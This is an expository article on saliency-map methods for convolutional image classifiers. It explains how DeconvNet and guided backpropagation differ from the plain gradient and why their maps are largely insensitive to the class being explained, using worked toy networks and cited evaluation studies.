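# Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and PatternNet: why some saliency maps ignore the class they are meant to explain

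## Saliency maps, class scores and class sensitivity (2013)

A saliency map marks which parts of an input matter for a neural network's output. For an image classifier, the map has the same shape as the photograph, and its bright spots mark the pixels that the method ranks as important. Two methods from the end of 2013 shaped much of the later work. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), used DeconvNet to trace the activity of units deep inside a network back to the pixels. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), took the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel. Guided backpropagation combined the two methods in 2014, and PatternNet, which learns part of its procedure from data, followed in 2017.

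DeconvNet and guided backpropagation produce sharper saliency maps than the plain gradient. But the maps look nearly the same whichever class a user asks about, even though they are meant to explain a classification. Understanding why requires knowing how a classifier computes its scores and how a signal travels back from a score to the pixels.

### How a convolutional classifier computes its scores

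Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, described the network now known as VGG-16, which many of the later experiments use. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of weights covering 3 by 3 pixels across all three colour channels. At every position in the image, the layer multiplies the pixel values by each filter's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, then replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive results unchanged. A unit is inactive for an image if it outputs zero.

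VGG-16 stacks thirteen such convolutional layers, each working on the output of the one before. At five points, a max-pooling step keeps only the largest number in every 2 by 2 block. Each step halves the width and height, so the 224 by 224 grid ends up 7 by 7. Three dense layers follow, in which every unit receives every number from the layer below. The network has 138 million parameters. It was trained on the 1,000-category version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of training images at 1,281,167.

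The last dense layer puts out 1,000 numbers, one per category. These are the class scores, or logits. They can be negative and have no fixed scale. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The softmax denominator contains every class score, so the probability of "cat" rises when the "dog" score falls, even if the cat score stays the same. Simonyan and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched for artificial images that would represent a class. Maximizing the probability can succeed by lowering the other classes' scores, and the images it produced were unimpressive, so they maximized the class score instead. Saliency maps have the same problem, because the derivative of $\log P_c$ is $\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$, which mixes the gradients of all 1,000 classes into a map meant to explain one.

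### Backpropagation to the pixels

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Training uses it to adjust the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues to the pixels. A dense layer multiplies the backward signal by its transposed weight matrix, and a convolutional layer applies its filters in flipped form. Max-pooling sends the signal only to the position that held the maximum. A ReLU passes the signal unchanged if the unit was active in the forward pass and blocks it otherwise. This rule is called the forward mask. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation depart from the true gradient at the ReLU step, where both set negative values of the backward signal to zero.

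For a network of dense layers and ReLUs the result is a product of matrices:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_{L-1}^\top D_{L-1}\, w_c$$

Here $W_l$ holds the weights of layer $l$, and $D_l$ is the forward mask, a diagonal matrix with a one for every active unit and a zero for every inactive one. The vector $w_c$ holds the last-layer weights that feed class $c$. Convolution and max-pooling fit the same form, because for a given image each multiplies its input by a matrix. The class affects this product only through $w_c$, at the far right. The other factors depend on the image and the weights and are the same for all 1,000 classes.

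For example, suppose a toy network has two inputs, $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, and three hidden units: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)=1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)=3$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-2x_1)=0$. Class A weights the hidden units by $(2,-1,5)$ and class B by $(-1,1,0)$, so their scores are $-1$ and $2$. The forward mask blocks the third unit for both classes, so class A's weight of 5 on it has no effect. The gradient of A's score is $(1,-3)$ and that of B's score is $(0,2)$, and they differ only because the starting weights differ.

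### The plain gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear classifier, $S_c(I)=w_c^\top I+b_c$, where the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel bears on the score. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^\top I+b, \qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

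A colour image gives three derivatives per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. To get one map, Simonyan et al. kept the largest in absolute value, $M_{ij}=\max_k |w_{ijk}|$ over the colour channels $k$. This discards the sign, so a bright pixel doesn't show whether increasing its value would raise or lower the score. Many papers call the result "the saliency map", but "plain gradient map" is a less ambiguous name because the other methods also produce saliency maps.

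By definition, a large derivative in the saliency map marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the class score most. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman also expected such pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they entered the localisation contest of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a program has to draw a box around the object it names. They treated pixels above the 95% quantile of the map as samples of the object and pixels below the 30% quantile as samples of the background, used a colour-segmentation algorithm to label the rest, and drew a box around the largest connected piece. They repeated this for the five highest-scoring classes. Their error was 46.4% without training on boxes. The winner, which had trained on boxes, had an error of 29.9%, while their entry from the year before, also trained on boxes, had an error of 50.0%.

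So the plain gradient does carry information about where the object is, and it takes a single backward pass to compute. But the contest result is weak evidence that the map is specific to the class. In a photograph with one main object, a method that marked the most conspicuous thing, whatever the class, would put its boxes in much the same places. The paper also shows maps only for the top-scoring class.

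Plain gradient maps also look grainy, with bright specks scattered over the object and often over the background. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives several possible reasons. The network may really rely on scattered pixels. An important feature may have saturated the score, so that it has a large effect overall but a small derivative at this point. The paper's own proposal is that the derivative of a ReLU network fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. When an image was shifted slightly in a random direction, too little for a person to see or for the classification to change, the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. *SmoothGrad* presents this explanation as plausible and calls for more evidence. Averaging the gradients of about 50 noisy copies of the image gives a less grainy map. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) is consistent with the explanation.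 It finds that the gradients of standard feedforward ReLU networks increasingly resemble white noise as depth grows, although its analysis covers networks at initialization, before training.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tested the idea that the noise in gradient maps reflects real features. They pasted a 10 by 10 patch of random pixel values into the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a network on these images. The patch could not help with the task, and test accuracy barely changed, but the plain gradient maps still highlighted it. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks let irrelevant features through their ReLUs, but they did not claim that these features cause all the noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes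 real features or comes from the method.

### Three questions behind one kind of picture

Kim and colleagues call the maps on their patch "untruthful", but whether they are depends on what the reader wants to know. The derivative there is correct, since changing those pixels slightly does change the score. It misleads only readers who take the map to show the evidence for the decision. Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) warn in *Explainable Deep Learning* that practitioners can interpret the same heatmap differently, especially when they do not know which method produced it. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) introduced PatternNet in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, where they distinguish three things that such a map might show.

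The plain gradient describes the function by showing how much changing each pixel would change a given class score. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are meant to recover the signal, the input pattern that made a given unit fire. An attribution measures how much each pixel contributed to the score the network gave.

Gradients and contributions can rank inputs differently even in a model with two inputs. Let the score be $3x_1+0.5x_2$ and the input $(0,4)$. The gradient is $(3,0.5)$, so the score is more sensitive to $x_1$. The natural contributions, weight times value, are $(0,2)$, so the whole score comes from $x_2$. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value zero, a map that multiplies gradient by input can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Neither the gradient nor the contributions reveal the signal. Identifying it requires knowing how the inputs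 vary together in the data, and the weights alone do not contain this information.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the best-known family of attribution methods. It starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed to each unit.

### Class sensitivity and parameter sensitivity

Class sensitivity is the degree to which a saliency map changes when one explains a different class score for the same image. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the network computes the dog score and the cat score with different last-layer weights, so the reasons for the two scores generally differ. A map that is the same for both scores cannot explain why the network preferred "dog".

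Parameter sensitivity is how much a saliency map changes when the network's weights change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argues that a map that does not depend on the weights is no use for debugging the model, because the weights encode what the model has learned. The paper compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that outlines objects without using a model. This output can look very like a saliency map, and can even fall on the parts of the image that seem relevant to the class.

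A map can change with the class and the weights without being a good explanation. Random noise generated anew for each class and each set of weights would change with both and explain nothing. The change also shouldn't always be large. Two breeds of terrier may have similar maps because they share most of their evidence, and some weight changes, such as swapping two filters together with their outgoing connections, leave the network's function unchanged. Researchers disagree about how much change to require.

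### Measuring how far two maps differ

Measuring either property requires a distance between two maps, and the choice of distance affects the result. The L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The toy network's gradients for its two classes, $(1,-3)$ and $(0,2)$, are about 5.1 apart, but preparing them for display removes most of this difference. Taking absolute values, as most displays do, gives $(1,3)$ and $(0,2)$, which are only 1.4 apart. Dividing each map by its largest entry, so that both use the full range of brightness, reduces the distance to 0.33.

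Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the pixels when ranked by value, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For the toy gradients it is −1 with signs and +1 without. Because signs can change the result, Adebayo and colleagues report it both ways.

Raw gradients have no natural brightness, so they need rescaling for display. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest and can leave the picture almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile. They also found that taking absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background yield gradients of opposite sign. To compare two classes, they scaled both maps from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other.

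The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing and compares small patches at the same position in two maps, $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B)=\ell\cdot s,\qquad \ell=\frac{2\,m_A m_B+c_1}{m_A^2+m_B^2+c_1},\qquad s=\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c_2}{v_A+v_B+c_2}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the patch means, $v_A$ and $v_B$ the variances, $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that depend on the range of values. Identical patches score 1. When Adebayo and colleagues compared plain gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random masks, the average SSIM was 0.00027, so unrelated pictures score near zero.

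A low SSIM can come from noise as well as from a real change in the map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise has zero covariance with anything. The factor $s$ then shrinks to $c_2/(v_A+v_B+c_2)$, which is tiny when the patches vary much, and normalizing the maps does not fix this. A low score is therefore better evidence of sensitivity for a method with smooth maps than for one with grainy maps, which will appear sensitive to any change at all.

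### The occlusion test

Another check needs only one map and tests whether the pixels it ranks highest matter to the network. One covers the highest-ranked pixels or patches first, runs the network again, and records how fast the class score or its probability falls. Zeiler and Fergus had already covered parts of images in 2013 to see which regions a classifier needed. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek and colleagues used the idea to grade maps by the area over the curve of falling scores. A larger area means that the map ranked influential regions near the top.

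Covering parts of the image weakens the test, because a photograph with grey squares in it resembles nothing in the training set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that it is hard to tell whether the prediction dropped because an important feature was removed or because the alteration disturbed the network. Binder and colleagues fill the patches from a blurred copy of the same image, which stays closer to ordinary photographs.

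A map can do well on this test without being sensitive to the class. In a picture of a single dog, covering the dog lowers the dog score, so a map that marks the dog for every class will do well. Detecting this failure would require covering the pixels that the map for one class ranks highest and checking whether that class's score falls more than the others.

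## The rules of DeconvNet and guided backpropagation (2013–2014)

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both began as ways to see what makes a single unit inside a network fire. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus wrote that researchers had little insight into why convolutional networks performed so well, and so could only improve them by trial and error. Filters in the first layer are easy to inspect because they apply to pixels, so each one can be viewed as a small picture. Filters in later layers apply to the outputs of the layer before, so they can't be viewed this way. One existing method was to search for an artificial image that excites the unit as strongly as possible. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this search needs a careful starting point and gives no information about how much an input can vary while the unit still responds. They wanted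 to show which pattern in a real photograph had activated the unit.

### How DeconvNet projects an activation back to the pixels

DeconvNet is short for deconvolutional network, a model that Zeiler and others introduced in 2011 for learning features without labels. The 2013 version runs the filters of an already trained classifier in reverse and does no learning.

The procedure starts with a forward pass on a photograph. The user picks one activation in one layer, such as the strongest response of one filter, and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. DeconvNet then works back towards the pixels, and at each layer it unpools, rectifies and filters, in that order.

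Max-pooling a block with the values 1, 5, 3 and 2 keeps the 5 but discards its position, which unpooling needs. DeconvNet therefore records the position of every maximum during the forward pass, in variables that Zeiler and Fergus called switches. If a signal of 4 reaches this block on the way back, DeconvNet puts it in the second position and sets the other three to zero.

The rectifying step, or backward ReLU, passes the backward signal through a ReLU at each layer. Zeiler and Fergus included it because the classifier's own ReLUs make every feature map non-negative, and they reasoned that a valid reconstruction of a feature map should be non-negative too. Whether a value in the backward signal passes depends only on its sign, not on whether the unit was active in the forward pass.

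The filtering step applies the transposed (flipped) filters. Zeiler and Fergus presented this as inverting the convolution. A matrix's transpose is its inverse only in special cases, such as rotations, so the backward signal is at best a rough reconstruction of the layer below.

Once the user has chosen an activation, the switches are the only part of the backward pass that depends on the image. Zeiler and Fergus pointed out that the switch settings are specific to each image, so the resulting projection resembles a small piece of the original. They also made the stronger claim that, because the network had learned to tell classes apart, the projections implicitly show which parts of the image are discriminative.

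### What Zeiler and Fergus found

Zeiler and Fergus applied DeconvNet to an eight-layer network they had trained on ImageNet. For a random selection of filters in each layer, they found the nine strongest activations across the validation images and projected each one back to the pixels. Filters in the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in various poses. The nine image patches for one filter in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the filter was responding to grass in the background.

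These pictures are less conclusive than they look, because each filter's pictures were made from its own nine patches. The pictures for a dog-face filter and a keyboard filter would differ even if the backward pass only redrew the patches. The grass example is better evidence because the projection left out the foreground objects.

Zeiler and Fergus also used DeconvNet to improve the network with which Krizhevsky and colleagues had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between, and the DeconvNet pictures of the second layer showed aliasing, a distortion caused by sampling too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell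 from 18.1% to 16.5% on the validation set. The pictures had helped them find a real defect, but they concerned the second layer and did not explain why the network chose a particular class.

Zeiler and Fergus also checked the projections by occlusion, moving a grey square across an image and recording the activity of the strongest filter in the fifth layer. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, and they took this as validating their other pictures. In two of the three images they showed, the region that excited the filter was not the one that mattered most for the classification. In a photograph of a car, the filter responded to the text on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph of people with a dog, the filter responded to the faces, while the classifier depended on the dog. So an accurate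 picture of what activates a unit can be a poor explanation of the class, even when that unit is the most active one in its layer.

### The link to the gradient

About a month later, Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet is almost the same calculation as backpropagation, differing in how it handles the ReLU. Both treat convolutional layers the same way, and DeconvNet's switches send the signal to the position of the maximum, as the derivative of max-pooling does. DeconvNet starts from the value of the chosen activation, whereas backpropagation starts from one, but this only rescales the result.

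This comparison affected how people used DeconvNet. Zeiler and Fergus had projected activations from convolutional layers. Simonyan and colleagues noted that gradient techniques work for a unit in any layer, and had applied them to the class scores in the last layer. If DeconvNet is backpropagation with a different rule at the ReLU, it can also start from a class score. But a reason for using the backward ReLU with a convolutional filter does not necessarily hold for a class score, and Simonyan and colleagues gave no new reason in their comparison.

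### A network without pooling

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper on whether convolutional networks need max-pooling. They replaced each pooling layer with a convolution that moves two pixels at a time, which shrinks the grid by the same factor. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, their best network of this kind had an error of 9.08%, against 9.74% for the corresponding network with max-pooling and 9.31% for a max-pooling network with an extra convolution, which they included to control for network size. On ImageNet they reached a top-1 error of 41.2%, against 40.7% for the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, which had about six times as many parameters.

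Springenberg and colleagues then used DeconvNet to see what the network had learned. A network without max-pooling has no switches, so DeconvNet still runs on it, but the output no longer depends on the input image. This helped with the first three layers, where they could draw each filter's preferred pattern without choosing an input image. For higher layers, DeconvNet did not produce sharp, recognizable structure. They attributed this to invariance. A unit in a high layer responds to many different images, so no single pattern represents it, and a useful picture has to show what the unit responded to in one particular image.

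Ordinary backpropagation depends on the image even without pooling, because the forward mask records which units were active. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined the two rules. At each ReLU they blocked the signal if the unit had been inactive in the forward pass, as backpropagation does, or if the backward signal was negative, as DeconvNet does. They called the method guided backpropagation because the signal from the higher layers adds guidance to the usual backward pass. In their account, the pattern of active ReLUs substitutes for the missing pooling switches.

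Springenberg et al. justified the backward ReLU differently from Zeiler and Fergus. They wanted to stop negative backward signals from flowing further down because these signals come from units that lower the activation being visualized. They acknowledged that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, and described the result as an "imputed version" of one.

Springenberg and colleagues replaced the larger steps in their trained ImageNet network with 2 by 2 max-pooling, which gave them switches to record. They then visualized strong activations in the top layers with plain backpropagation, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches. DeconvNet failed completely without them and did worse than guided backpropagation even with them. They suspected that adding pooling after training had put DeconvNet at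 a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on CaffeNet, a standard network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures than DeconvNet.

All of this evidence is visual. Springenberg and colleagues claimed that their method gives sharper pictures of the image regions a unit responds to, and their figures support the claim about sharpness. Unlike Zeiler and Fergus, they did not cover the highlighted regions to see whether the activation fell.

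### The backward step at one ReLU

Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass and $R$ the backward signal that arrives at it from above. The three methods pass the following signal down to the layer below:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Plain gradient:}\quad & T = \mathbb{1}[z>0]\; R\\
\text{DeconvNet:}\quad & T = \mathbb{1}[R>0]\; R\\
\text{Guided backpropagation:}\quad & T = \mathbb{1}[z>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R>0]\; R
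\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The factor $\mathbb{1}[z>0]$ is the forward mask and the factor $\mathbb{1}[R>0]$ is the backward ReLU. With two possible signs for each number there are four cases:

| Forward input $z$ | Backward signal $R$ | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
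| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeconvNet lets a positive signal through a unit that was switched off, so the unit's filter contributes to the map although it contributed nothing to the score. Guided backpropagation blocks this signal. Both methods discard the signal at a unit that was active and lowered the output. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) point out in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that all three methods give the same map for a linear model, which has no ReLUs. Any difference between them comes from the cases in the table's second and third rows.

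Discarding negative signals has a side effect that the original justification does not address. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced a rival method called DeepLIFT, warns that both modified rules can fail to highlight inputs that count against the output. They can also miss inputs that count in its favour. Take the score $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ at the input $(0.2,0.2)$. The ReLU outputs 0.6, so the score is 0.4, and a small increase in either input raises the score by the same amount. The plain gradient is therefore $(1,1)$. But the backward signal that reaches the ReLU is −1, so DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both set it to zero and the map is blank. Without that step, the signal would have become positive one layer further down, where it is multiplied by another −1. In a deep network, both rules therefore keep only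 those paths from the output to the input on which the backward signal is positive at every ReLU.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that a later paper reinvented guided backpropagation under the name DeSaliNet. Kim and colleagues proposed RectGrad, which includes the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation rules as special cases. Guided backpropagation leaves open which ReLUs to modify. The CLEVR-XAI experiments include one variant that modifies every ReLU in the network and another that modifies only those in the convolutional layers, so two maps labelled "guided backpropagation" may come from different calculations.

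### An example with five hidden units

A small network shows how the backward ReLU can remove the difference between two classes. The input is $x=(1,1)$, and the network has five hidden ReLU units, no biases and two class scores.

| Hidden unit | Weights on the input | Output | Weight for class A | Weight for class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 2 |
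| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The score of class A is $1+1-2-1=-1$ and that of class B is $-1-2+2+2=1$, so class B scores higher. The fifth unit is inactive and adds nothing to either score.

The backward signal arriving at each hidden unit is its weight in the class's column. For the plain gradient, the forward mask removes the fifth unit's signal and keeps the other four with their signs. Class A gives $(1,0)+(0,1)-2(1,0)-(0,1)=(-1,0)$, and class B gives the exact opposite, $-(1,0)-2(0,1)+2(1,0)+2(0,1)=(1,0)$. Raising $x_1$ therefore lowers the score of class A and raises that of class B, while a small change to $x_2$ affects neither.

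Guided backpropagation also removes the fifth unit, and then drops every negative weight. Class A keeps units 1 and 2, which gives $(1,0)+(0,1)=(1,1)$. Class B keeps units 3 and 4, which gives $2(1,0)+2(0,1)=(2,2)$. After scaling for display, both maps are $(1,1)$. The maps don't show that the two classes rely on different units, because units 1 and 3 have the same input weights, and so do units 2 and 4. Both maps also mark $x_2$ as strongly as $x_1$, although $x_2$ has no influence on either score at this input.

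DeconvNet drops the negative weights but keeps the fifth unit. Class A gives $(1,0)+(0,1)+(-1,0)=(0,1)$ and class B gives $2(1,0)+2(0,1)+(-1,0)=(1,2)$.

| Method | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| DeconvNet | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |

The DeconvNet maps differ after scaling, but only because of the fifth unit. Without it they would be $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, as in guided backpropagation. So the only information about the class in these maps comes from a unit that did not contribute to the classification. The network also has no pooling, so DeconvNet would return the same two maps for any other input, which is the problem Springenberg's group encountered.

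The example is limited in two ways. The plain gradients differ only in sign, so they would also look identical in a display that takes absolute values. The weights were also chosen to produce the effect, and they include two pairs of duplicate filters, which a trained network need not have. Duplicates are not essential, however, since Nie and colleagues proved that in a network with random weights and many filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image whichever class it starts from.

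### Networks with other activation functions

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth activation function. Two common ones are the GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the SiLU, $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both resemble the ReLU for large positive or negative inputs but dip below zero in between. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) gives their minimum values as about −0.17 for the GELU and −0.28 for the SiLU.

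This undermines the reasoning behind both modified rules. Zeiler and Fergus rectified the backward signal because ReLU feature maps are never negative, but with a GELU or SiLU they can be. These functions also have no clear line between active and inactive units. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, makes a similar point. It treats each feature as either activated or depressed, meaning that the unit's output is positive or zero, and this fails for functions that take both signs.

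The forward mask can also be defined as either of two quantities, the gate that multiplies the input or the derivative. For a ReLU, both are the same zero or one. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, show that they differ for smooth functions. For the SiLU, the gate is $\sigma(z)$ and the derivative is $\sigma(z)+z\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. At $z=-3$ the gate is about 0.05 and the derivative about −0.09. A negative derivative reverses the sign of the backward signal, so the order of the steps in guided backpropagation matters. A signal of 1 becomes −0.09 if one rectifies first and then multiplies by the derivative, and zero if one multiplies first. For a ReLU, both orders give the same result. Satkiewicz and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying by the gate and omitting the backward ReLU, which makes their method different from guided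 backpropagation.

Captum, a PyTorch library of explanation methods, implements guided backpropagation and DeconvNet by changing the backward pass at every ReLU module in the network. If a network uses only GELUs or SiLUs, the code changes nothing and returns the plain gradient under the name of guided backpropagation. The same happens with ReLUs written as function calls instead of modules, though the documentation warns that the method will not work properly in that case.

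### From single units to class decisions

Springenberg and colleagues had already made pictures for class scores as well as for units in middle layers. They started each class picture from the largest activation in the layer just before the softmax, where each unit holds the score of one class, so the picture was always for the class that the network ranked first. They described both kinds of picture as the image regions that describe a unit.

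By 2016, researchers were using these methods to explain classifications. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, grouped DeconvNet, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation together as methods that compute how much each pixel contributed to an activation. They ran them on VGG-16 for photographs of an indigo bunting and a saxophone, and concluded that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the features important for the classification. They also compared guided backpropagation maps from four networks, with top-1 errors from 41.8% down to 23.4%, and reported that the more accurate networks focused more sharply on the features that contributed to the result. They computed every map for the correct class, which the network had also predicted, so they did not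 test whether the maps would change for a different class.

The methods were also easy to adopt. In TorchRay, another PyTorch library, the guided rule takes only a few lines of code. Captum lets the user choose the class to explain, and its documentation describes the result as attribution scores for that class, a claim that neither of the original papers made.

The change of purpose matters because the two questions need different evidence. Someone who asks what made a unit fire can reasonably look only at the inputs that increased its activation. A classification depends on comparing scores, which negative contributions also affect. In the five-unit network, class A has positive contributions of 2 and negative contributions of −3, while class B has 4 and −3. Class A's score is below zero only because of its negative contributions, which guided backpropagation discards. A user who wants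 to know why the network rejected class A would need to see them.

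## Maps that look alike for every class, and attempts to put the class back (2016–2025)

DeconvNet did well in a 2015 comparison that scored saliency maps by occlusion, but the comparison covered only one class per image, so it could not show whether the maps depend on the class. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) changed the unit from which the backward pass starts and found that the maps hardly changed. Later methods tried to make the maps depend on the class, either by multiplying a detailed map by a class-specific one or by subtracting a map for other classes.

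### The occlusion ranking of 2015

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* compares the plain gradient, DeconvNet and LRP on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet and two sets of scene photographs, SUN397 and MIT Places. Samek and colleagues used each map to rank the 9 by 9 squares of its image. They then replaced the 100 highest-ranked squares, one after another, with random pixel values, which altered 15.7% of the image. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the class score after $k$ replacements, the grade is the average fall over all steps:

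$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the average over all images. Suppose a score starts at 10 and two squares together lower it to 5. A map that ranks the more important square first might give scores of 10, 6 and 5, for a grade of $(0+4+5)/3=3$. The opposite order might give 10, 9 and 5, for a grade of 2.

LRP had the highest grade on all three collections. DeconvNet came second, well above a random ranking, and the plain gradient came last. On SUN397 the plain gradient did worse than the random ranking. Samek and colleagues suggested that the SUN397 photographs differ from the MIT Places photographs used to train the network, so the derivatives described regions of the input space that training had not covered. They published the grades only as curves. Their table gives the file sizes of the maps, because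 noisy pictures compress badly. For ImageNet, the average PNG file was 177 kilobytes for the plain gradient, 164 for DeconvNet and 154 for LRP. File size measures how tidy a map is, not whether it describes the network correctly.

Samek and colleagues computed every map for the class the network predicted, so DeconvNet's second place is weak evidence about its class sensitivity. They changed the class in one small demonstration, using a handwritten-digit classifier without pooling. When they explained a "3" as if the network had called it a "9", LRP gave negative values to the gap in the upper left, where a stroke would have closed the loop of the 9. DeconvNet could not show evidence against the 9 because it discards negative signals. The versions of LRP in this comparison keep negative contributions, but many later experiments used versions that don't.

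### Mixing the backward rules

Mahendran and Vedaldi treated the plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation as one family. All three run the network in reverse and reuse pooling switches, forward masks or both, recorded in the forward pass. The two researchers varied the pooling and ReLU rules separately. At a pooling layer, the backward signal went either to the recorded position of the maximum or always to the centre of the block. At a ReLU, they applied the forward mask, the backward ReLU, both or neither. This gave eight methods, including the original three.

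| Rule at the ReLU | With pooling switches | With the signal sent to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mask and backward ReLU | Guided backpropagation | No name |
| Backward ReLU only | DeconvNet | No name |
| Forward mask only | Plain gradient | No name |
| Neither | No name | No name |

They ran all eight on a photograph of a trilobite, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. The fossil's outlines appeared only in the methods with a backward ReLU. Adding the forward mask made the picture much sharper, while the pooling switches improved it only slightly. The method with both ReLU rules and no switches gave a recognizable trilobite, arguably crisper than DeconvNet's.

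The switches nevertheless hold a lot of information about the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained a second network to rebuild the photograph from the first network's output, with the switches, the masks or both as extra input. Compared with masks alone, the reconstruction error was 36% lower with switches alone and 46% lower with both. A trained network can use the recorded positions to place detail, whereas the fixed backward rules rely mostly on the signs. Neither the masks nor the switches depend on the class being explained.

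### Changing the unit

To test whether the pictures describe the chosen unit, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through the image classifier AlexNet. They kept the masks and switches from the forward pass and changed only the starting point of the backward pass, using the most active unit, a random unit, or a random non-negative mixture of all units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, and they differed least when the backward pass started from the class scores. They concluded that the masks and switches determine most of the picture.

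This adds to the doubt about Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, which they made for each filter from the photographs that activated it most strongly.

A segmentation experiment gave similar evidence. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the maps to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. They scored the result by its overlap with a hand-drawn outline, divided by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, the plain gradient scored 57.1%, guided backpropagation 55.6% and DeconvNet 48.3%. A fixed blob in the middle of the image scored 46.3%. Only 215 of the 445 categories in this collection were among the 1,000 that the network had learned, so the backward pass often started from the score of a wrong class, but the maps still highlighted the object.

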